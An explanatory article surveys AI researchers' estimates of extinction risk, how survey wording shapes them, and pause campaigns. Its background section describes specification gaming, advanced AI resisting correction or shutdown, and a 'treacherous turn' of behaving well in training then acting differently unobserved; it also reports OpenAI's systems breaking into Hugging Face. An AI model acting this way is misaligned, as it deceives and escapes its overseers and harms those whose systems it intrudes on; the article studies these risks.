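# AI researchers' views on extinction risk and their relations with campaigns to halt AI development

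## Background: the risk, the researchers and the campaigners

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Their estimates of the probability range from nearly zero to nearly one. Even those with similar estimates often disagree about whether people should stop building more capable systems. Several groups now campaign for a halt, and researchers who fear these outcomes disagree about whether the campaigns help.

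### Extinction, disempowerment and p(doom)

Extinction means the death of all humans, while disempowerment means humanity's permanent and severe loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. For example, AI systems might run the world while billions of people go on living, perhaps comfortably, with no way to regain control. In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count both outcomes as existential risks because humanity could not recover from either. They reserve "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible. A war that killed a billion people would be catastrophic in their sense, and existential only if civilisation never recovered.

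P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on internet forums around 2009 and reached the newspapers in 2023. People who use it don't agree on exactly which outcome it covers or by what date. Some also assume that someone will build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks), while others account for the chance that nobody will. Someone who puts 10% on extinction by 2100 and 40% on permanent loss of control at any date could honestly give either figure as their p(doom).

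Estimates of extinction risk can vary with the wording of the question, even in a carefully worded survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 1,321 researchers how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. They asked another 661 how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcomes, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction (people could also use AI to kill each other), so the second event cannot be more likely than the first, yet its median was twice as high. No respondent saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%. But two journalists could correctly quote 5% and 10% from the same survey and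 leave readers thinking that experts had changed their minds. Neither figure is a probability of extinction alone, because both questions also include disempowerment.

### The basic worry

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its aims line by line. A system can score well while pursuing something its developers never intended. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Small failures already occur. Grey and Segerie describe "specification gaming", in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. When the system is weak, its developers notice and retrain it. The worry is that a system more capable than its developers would have reason to resist correction, because almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched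 on and keeps its aim. It would also be better than people at the planning needed to resist. It might behave well throughout training and act differently only once nobody could stop it, which Grey and Segerie call a treacherous turn. The system would not need to be malicious to do any of this. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that people who hold this view often cite the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that makes paperclips so single-mindedly that it uses up everything else, including people.

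The argument depends on such a capable system existing, and some critics dispute that premise. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, grants that current systems can improve parts of their own machinery, including algorithms used in their training. But he denies that this is close to a system that sustains its own improvement without people. He compares the gap to the one between making a cell's components in a laboratory and making a living cell.

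### Who counts as a researcher, and who as a campaigner

News coverage often runs together three populations: AI researchers at large, AI safety researchers, and halt campaigners.

AI researchers are people who publish on or build AI systems, whatever their specialism. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at five large conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 responded. Most AI researchers work on making systems more capable or on applying them, and their jobs do not involve thinking about extinction. They know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues caution that this does not make them good forecasters or experts in the politics and economics that also affect the outcome.

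AI safety researchers work mainly on reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI, by technical or policy means. Some work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and others work in universities, non-profits and government institutes. The phrase "AI safety research" is also used more broadly. Grace and colleagues defined it for their respondents as any AI-related research aimed primarily at minimising risks, and one version of their question listed work on biased models as an example. The 70% of respondents who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority were therefore not all expressing worry about extinction.

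A halt campaigner is someone who publicly demands that developers stop building more capable AI, either until stated conditions are met (a pause) or permanently (a ban). Campaigners need not have technical training or a particularly high p(doom).

These groups overlap, since a safety researcher who publishes technical papers is also an AI researcher, and some safety researchers campaign for a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of them. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent most of its history on the mathematics of alignment, and he now argues publicly that nobody should build superintelligence. Most safety researchers at frontier developers, by contrast, work to improve the safety of the systems that campaigners want stopped.

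Journalists group these people differently. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) puts researchers and advocates together as "safetyists", people who do safety work and also call publicly for regulation. The guide separates them from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funds much of this work. This grouping is reasonable for a listener new to the subject, but it omits the many safety researchers who stay out of public argument.

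Researchers and advocates in "AI ethics", such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, are a separate group who often appear in the same articles. They study harms that AI already causes, including biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. They also favour regulation, but according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, they tend to think that people overstate the speed of AI progress, and many regard talk of human-level AI as a distraction from present harms.

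### From a small circle to the front pages

Klainerman traces the idea to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who argued in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humans would need to make, and to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In a 1983 essay, Vinge predicted that machines would design their own successors at an accelerating pace.

Yudkowsky started a research programme in 2000 when, aged 20, he co-founded the institute that later became MIRI. At first he hoped to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he had decided that such a machine would probably destroy humanity unless somebody first solved the alignment problem, and the institute changed course with him. Singal calls him a defector from the optimists' camp. He also founded the "rationalist" movement, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning, and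 for years many of the people who took the argument seriously had come across it there. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject into academia. He set out the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper, founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, which introduced the argument to engineers and investors who had never read a rationalist forum.

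Some of those readers started companies, and others funded them. OpenAI's backers, including Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to control the technology, as The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* recounts. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI because he thought it took the dangers too lightly, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Fear of advanced AI had thus helped to create two of the companies competing to build it by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

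In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, began to warn in public that their field might produce something people could not control. Their warnings made the concern harder to dismiss as one held only by outsiders. But there was no consensus among researchers. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with both men, repeatedly said that their fears were overblown.

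### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the non-profit institute, organised the letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, and that outside auditors check compliance. The signatories said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

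Thousands of people signed the letter, including Musk, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter covered propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control over civilisation, so people signed for different reasons, and a signature is poor evidence of the signer's p(doom).

No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little, and in *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Gebru and her co-authors on an earlier critique of language models objected that the signatories focused on imagined future minds and neglected the people whom existing systems were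 already harming.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

Ten weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no more specific proposals. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, including Hinton and Bengio, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

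Klainerman finds it paradoxical that some of the most aggressive AI developers signed the statement. Its brevity explains much of this, because signing commits nobody to a probability of extinction or to a policy. Someone who wants a ban can sign it, and so can someone who thinks the safest course is for a careful company to reach superintelligence first. The statement is good evidence that many leading researchers considered extinction a risk worth serious effort, but almost no evidence of what they wanted done.

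In November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It is hard to say how much the statement contributed to this, since ChatGPT had already drawn ministers' attention to AI. The statement's effect on the companies is easier to trace, at least in Altman's case. According to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, he told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models, and by mid-2025 he was describing progress as gradual and manageable. In September 2026, after OpenAI's systems had broken into the AI start-up Hugging Face, he said that it might be time to slow down.

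### The word "doomer"

Critics called the people in this account "doomers", a word with earlier uses outside AI. On internet forums of the 2000s, a doomer was someone who expected the oil to run out and society to collapse. By 2018, users of the message board 4chan had turned the doomer into a cartoon character, a man in his twenties who has stopped trying. Commentators soon applied the word to people who thought it too late to avert climate catastrophe. All of these uses suggest despair, which is a poor description of the people called doomers in the debate over AI.

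AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes several meanings of the term. It can refer to anyone who thinks AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it, which includes many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies. It can also mean someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks extinction is highly probable but still worth fighting. Fatalists, who think extinction is inevitable and efforts to prevent it are pointless, are rare in discussions of AI. The Standard applies the word to both Amodei, who trains frontier models, and Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to train them.

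The word "doomer" is used mostly by opponents, often with contempt. Texas Public Radio reports that rival factions apply it derisively to effective altruists. Some journalists also use it neutrally as a short label, as do some people who work on AI risk. *some reasons to not say doomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues mainly that the label turns a p(doom), a belief that should change with the evidence, into a group identity, which people find much harder to revise. AISafety.info adds that the word conflates how likely someone thinks extinction is with what they want done about it. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed names for the estimate alone, from "AGI-wary" for a p(doom) of around 2–20% to "AGI-grim" for one above 80%, with separate terms for views on whether and when to build such systems.

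People who still say "doomer" can fairly reply that they need a short name and the alternatives are worse. "AI safety" now covers much work unrelated to extinction. The forum essay suggests "AI pessimist", but that would describe both Yudkowsky and Gebru, who thinks his argument is a distraction. Yudkowsky's own suggestion, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on.

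## What surveys of AI researchers find, and how the question shapes the answer

Open letters show which researchers will publicly express a worry, but not how likely they think the outcome is, so several groups have surveyed large numbers of researchers. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known result is the median of 5% that Grace and colleagues reported from the 2023 round. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on that theme. The figure is more defensible than many of its critics suppose, but it means less than the headlines implied.

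### Whom AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, though in 2022 it invited only a random half of the authors. There were 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, which raised the number of respondents to 2,778. Where Grace and colleagues checked, people who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample, which suggests that the 2023 results can still be compared with earlier rounds.

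For the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 15% of the remaining researchers replied. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50 because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results after peer review, and AI Impacts has released a reanalysis with open-source code.

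### Four versions of the question

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions that bear on extinction. One was about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume such machines would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five outcomes, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

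The other question asked directly for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random. Two were the wordings compared earlier, on "future AI advances" and on human inability to control AI. The third asked about future AI advances "within the next 100 years".

| What respondents estimated | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
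| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar from inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

In 2016 AI Impacts asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes, and the median was again 5%. In 2023 the 655 people whose question included the 100-year limit gave a mean only 1.8 points lower than those asked the same question without it. A gap of that size could be due to chance, so the respondents who expect a catastrophe seem mostly to expect it within a century.

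The means in the first two rows are harder to reconcile. "Extremely bad" is at least as broad as "extinction or similar", and respondents were told to assume that very capable machines would arrive, so one would expect the first row to have the higher mean. In 2023, however, its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the second row. Some respondents might reasonably class permanent disempowerment as merely "bad", which would explain part of the difference. The format probably explains some of it too, because people who must divide 100% among five outcomes have four alternatives in front of them when they decide how much to give the worst one, while people answering a single question about extinction don't.

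The trend also depends on which row of the table is used. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell by about a third, while the mean for extinction from future AI advances rose by half a percentage point. A writer could honestly report that researchers were becoming less worried or that nothing had changed, but the second reading seems safer because three of the four medians can be compared with the earlier round and none of them moved. OpenAI released ChatGPT and both of the 2023 open letters appeared between the two rounds, so the answers should have jumped if researchers were only repeating the news.

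### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose ten researchers give these answers: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median, midway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The answers add up to 164, so the mean is 16.4%. Two people account for 120 of the 164. If the most worried of the ten went from 70% to 100%, the mean would rise to 19.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

These invented answers have nearly the same median and mean as the real ones from 2023, which were similarly lopsided, with many small numbers and a long tail of large ones. Quoting only the median of 5% hides the minority who consider catastrophe about as likely as not, while quoting only the mean of 16% makes the typical researcher sound far more worried than he or she is. The share of respondents above some threshold is often more informative. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents put at least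 a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, gives the main figures. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580. On the version of the extinction question about future AI advances, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across all three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

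The median had doubled in a year, but the mean had risen by only about two points. People favour round numbers when they answer such questions, so the median tends to jump from one round number to another. In the example above, if the two researchers who answered 5% had answered 10% instead, the median would have doubled to 10% while the mean rose only from 16.4% to 17.4%. A median reaches 10% as soon as half of the respondents answer 10% or more, and the pooled share who did so in 2024 was barely over half. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried during 2024, but they did not become twice as worried.

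The answers are now two years old and were given long before OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, so they can't be taken as the views of researchers in late 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on at least one newer survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though that is a view about policy and not a probability. Portfolio also relays a warning from AI Impacts that the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from frontier developers, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The survey is therefore most likely to miss the people who know most about unreleased systems, and it is hard to guess whether their answers would have raised or lowered the average.

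### How far wording can move the numbers

Researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is framed. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Respondents asked about occupations first considered when machines could replace surgeons, truck drivers and two other specific occupations, and thinking through concrete cases may have made them more cautious.

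Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a number of years or a probability. When some respondents were given a probability and asked for a number of years, their answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years. When others were given a number of years and asked for a probability, their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

The extinction questions look steadier by comparison, with medians of 5% or 10% in every version. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that a similar question in a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues produced a median of 2%. Most people would consider even these small probabilities alarming. But the agreement among AI Impacts' own versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents typed in a percentage in every version. If that format raises answers, it raises them in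 all the versions.

Some evidence suggests that the form of the question affects the answer. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group gave a percentage. The other first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. If AI researchers respond in the same way, those who answer 5% could mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

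AI Impacts replies that, to Grace's knowledge, nobody has replicated the effect. It also argues that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. And if 5% meant something tiny, it is unclear what the many answers of 10%, 20% and 50% meant. Grace also expects that an effect this strong would lead people to lower their estimates sharply as they thought more about the subject and came across other rare events. In her data, the respondents who had thought most about it gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

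These replies make it unlikely that respondents who wrote 5% meant something like one in a million, but they don't show that the typical respondent had a settled estimate beforehand. Many had probably never put a number on extinction risk and made one up in a few seconds. If so, their answers still show that they don't dismiss the possibility, but the exact figure depends a good deal on the question's format. AI Impacts could settle much of this by giving a random share of its next respondents the "1 in X" version.

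### The University College London survey

A University College London survey of 4,260 researchers, conducted in June and July 2024, seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. When asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and hype all came up more often. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal" technology whose harms come from the way people use it.

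Both surveys can be right. A researcher could be nearly certain that AI will flood the internet with falsehoods, put the chance of extinction at 10%, and expect AI to bring cures for several diseases. She would tell University College London that misinformation worries her most and that the benefits outweigh the risks, and she would tell AI Impacts that the chance of extinction is 10%. Her answers are consistent, but the first would count as evidence that researchers care little about extinction and the second as evidence that they take it seriously.

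Many respondents to AI Impacts' surveys are optimistic about AI but still see a real chance of disaster. In the 2023 round, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the 2024 round, Portfolio reports, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% felt the same about a very powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The same respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

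The 3% is also a narrow count, because O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the written answers into 51 categories, some of which cover overlapping fears. "Alignment and control" accounted for another 4.0% of answers and "disempowerment" for 1.0%. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, still a small minority, since one answer could fall into up to three categories. The survey is good evidence that extinction is not the foremost concern of most AI researchers and that the field is not gripped by dread. It can't show that researchers consider the risk of extinction negligible, because nobody asked them how likely it was.

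The two samples differ as well. O'Donovan and colleagues drew theirs from authors with papers on an online preprint archive, including scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. AI Impacts invites only researchers who have published at selective AI venues. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and report a response rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire out of 99,516 invited. AI Impacts puts the O'Donovan survey's rate at 4%, which matches the number of people whose answers reached the final analysis. AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had a higher response rate than either figure.

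O'Donovan and colleagues also object to AI Impacts' approach on principle. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and leaves them no room to say that they would describe the risks differently. This is a fair complaint about a single number that newspapers quote by itself. But an open question favours harms that people have already seen, and asking people for one worry leaves their other worries unrecorded.

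### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures. It surveyed 272 experts from many countries in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. If organisations and governments took no further measures, they thought 18 of the 24 each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons. Even if governments and companies adopted practical safeguards, the experts still put five of the risks above 10%.

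"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the AI Impacts questions. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. A million deaths would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive, and a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks that cost more than $100 billion would qualify without killing anyone. Somebody could therefore consistently assign a 20% probability to a catastrophe in this sense by 2030 and 0.1% to extinction.

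Adding the 18 probabilities together would also be wrong because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts may have pictured different harms when they judged the same risk, and that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%.

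Press coverage leaves out most of this. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's view that there is a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, and shortly afterwards gives the Delphi result as a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. NDTV states the thresholds but merges 18 separate estimates, each of at least 10%, into a single 10% chance. A reader who sees the same percentage twice in quick succession will naturally assume the experts agree with Hinton.

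### Who answers, and who stays silent

Most researchers who receive a survey ignore it, and the self-selected group who reply can be very far from typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers an audience at Harvard gave to a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. Much of the gap is probably due to who turned up, but not all of it, because the Harvard respondents chose from ranges instead of typing a number and answered more than two years later.

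AI Impacts' headline result depends heavily on how the researchers who did not reply would have answered. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. Out of every 100 researchers whom the invitation reached, 15 replied, so about nine are known to hold that view. For the median of all 100 to be 5% or more, another 41 of the 85 who did not reply, or roughly half, must hold it too.

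AI Impacts has looked for signs that people who answered its surveys hold different views from those who did not. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. In 2022 Grace sent out invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and saw no systematic difference in the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

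Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but only about one in ten of the researchers invited were women, so this can't have changed the result much. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and those who did reply gave higher estimates of extinction risk than others, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall figure.

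The most convincing check addresses the suspicion that people worried about AI risk were especially likely to take the survey. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the full sample. Only 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them were safety researchers with very high estimates, removing them would lower the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was also 5%.

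This check deals with enthusiasts who were keen to take part, but it can't detect people who know the argument for extinction risk well, think it is nonsense, and decline to help a project they associate with it. Grace knows of a few researchers who stayed away because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave people who did not want to take part a link to explain why. Twelve did so, and two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research, such as helping people who want to slow AI progress make their case. Twelve people out of many thousands is very little evidence. Grace says that, going by this tiny informal poll, such objectors would make up something like 10% of those who don't reply, but she thinks the true share is probably lower.

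Suppose the 10% figure is still right and all of these objectors would have answered zero. Of 100 researchers, between eight and nine would then be objectors who did not respond. If the other 91 or so resembled the actual respondents, about 53 of the 100 would still give at least 5%, so the median would remain at or above 5%. The margin is not large, because the median would fall below 5% if objectors made up around a sixth of nonrespondents. The conclusion that many AI researchers take the risk seriously is therefore much safer than the conclusion that more than half of them do.

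Selection can also work in the other direction, because someone who thought in 2015 that AI would probably kill everyone had a good reason to choose another career. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that surveys of AI researchers over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

Critics also point out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace replies that her team has little reason to please anyone because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. The precautions described above are better evidence than her assurances, because outsiders can inspect them.

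### Experts in AI are not experts in forecasting

The most serious objection, which would apply even if every researcher had replied, is that people who know the technology well may still be poor forecasters, as Grace and colleagues themselves caution. The respondents' record on questions closer to their own field gives some reason for doubt. Between 2016 and 2022, their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next fourteen months, it moved 13 years closer. Forecasters who understood the pace of their field well should not have needed such a large correction, though it was sensible to update after ChatGPT.

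In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in earlier prediction contests. Both groups estimated when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. It will eventually be clear which group was closer. Nobody can check an extinction forecast in the same way, because no one would be alive to confirm extinction, and survival would not prove a 5% estimate wrong.

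Grace accepts that the estimates are rough but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that the surveys disprove the claim, once common, that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. If true, that would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. The second is that policymakers have to guess at the danger whether they regulate AI or leave it alone, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know the technology.

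Her first argument holds even if the researchers are poor forecasters, because it concerns only what they believe. The second supports a more limited use of the numbers. A minister can reasonably infer from them that the danger deserves serious investigation. It would be a mistake to choose a policy that made sense at 10% but not at 5%, because changing a few words in the question can shift the answer from one figure to the other.

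## What AI safety researchers themselves estimate

AI safety researchers tend to give higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" was before 2100. The mean answer was 34% and the median was 25%, compared with a median of 10% among AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. But safety researchers are far from unanimous, and people who already feared AI had more reason than others to join the field.

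### The 2026 summit survey

The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more.

The question did not mention AI, so respondents also had to count other risks they feared, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The group's median estimate for AI alone was therefore at most 25%, though probably not much lower among people so preoccupied with AI. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another said that deliberately handing the future to AI successors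 who shared many human values would not count as disempowerment.

Critics objected to the guest list. One thought the organisers had chosen people partly for agreeing with a cluster of research groups close to effective altruism, then given them memos by its leading members. This critic guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking on AI safety. An organiser agreed that the event selects for a certain outlook but said many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another critic wanted more of the sharpest dissenters from MIRI, the halt campaigns and academic machine learning. More people from MIRI would probably have raised the median and more academics would have lowered it, so it is hard to say which way the guest list biased the result.

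The organisers also asked whether various causes should get more or less money and effort, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to seize permanent power had the most support, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more spent on it. Work against takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, even though the respondents' median estimate was 25%. The question was about changes to current spending, so someone could think misaligned AI is the greatest danger but that other dangers are more neglected. Some respondents may also have assumed a fixed budget, in which case they could give one cause more only by giving another less.

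The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more to address misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less.

Asked to pick up to three kinds of work for significant extra investment, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. One respondent complained that a slowdown or pause should have been its own category, and said they would have given it "much more".

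### Two surveys from 2021

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, surveyed people doing long-term AI research at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely this outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

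Bensinger's 30% and the summit's 25% come from different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that safety researchers have become less worried. Bensinger set no time limit, and his question covered any future drastically worse than it might have been, even if no one died or lost control. The summit question also covered causes other than AI.

Everyone in Bensinger's survey answered the same questions, so differences in wording can't explain the gaps between its groups. The mean estimate of the risk from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended was 80% among respondents from MIRI and about 21% among those from OpenAI, though both groups were small. An average for "AI safety researchers" therefore depends heavily on how many of them work at MIRI.

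At about the same time, another team asked 75 safety and governance researchers for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including through deliberate misuse. The median answer was 10% and the mean 23%, lower than in Bensinger's survey even though his question covered only unintended behaviour. One likely reason is that only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. MIRI can't be the whole explanation, because Bensinger's median was still 26% among respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. The second team also had respondents choose from a menu with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal, while Bensinger's respondents wrote in their own number.

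### What individual researchers say

Quotations from individual researchers attract more attention than surveys and are even harder to compare. The estimates below date from 2026, except for Nora Belrose's.

| Researcher | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 10 years | over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | 10 years | about 10% |
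| Neel Nanda | human extinction | none reported | at least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | human extinction | none reported | about 50% |
| Buck Shlegeris | AI takeover | 10 years | about 35% |
| Paul Christiano, September | irreversible loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Paul Christiano, September | irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
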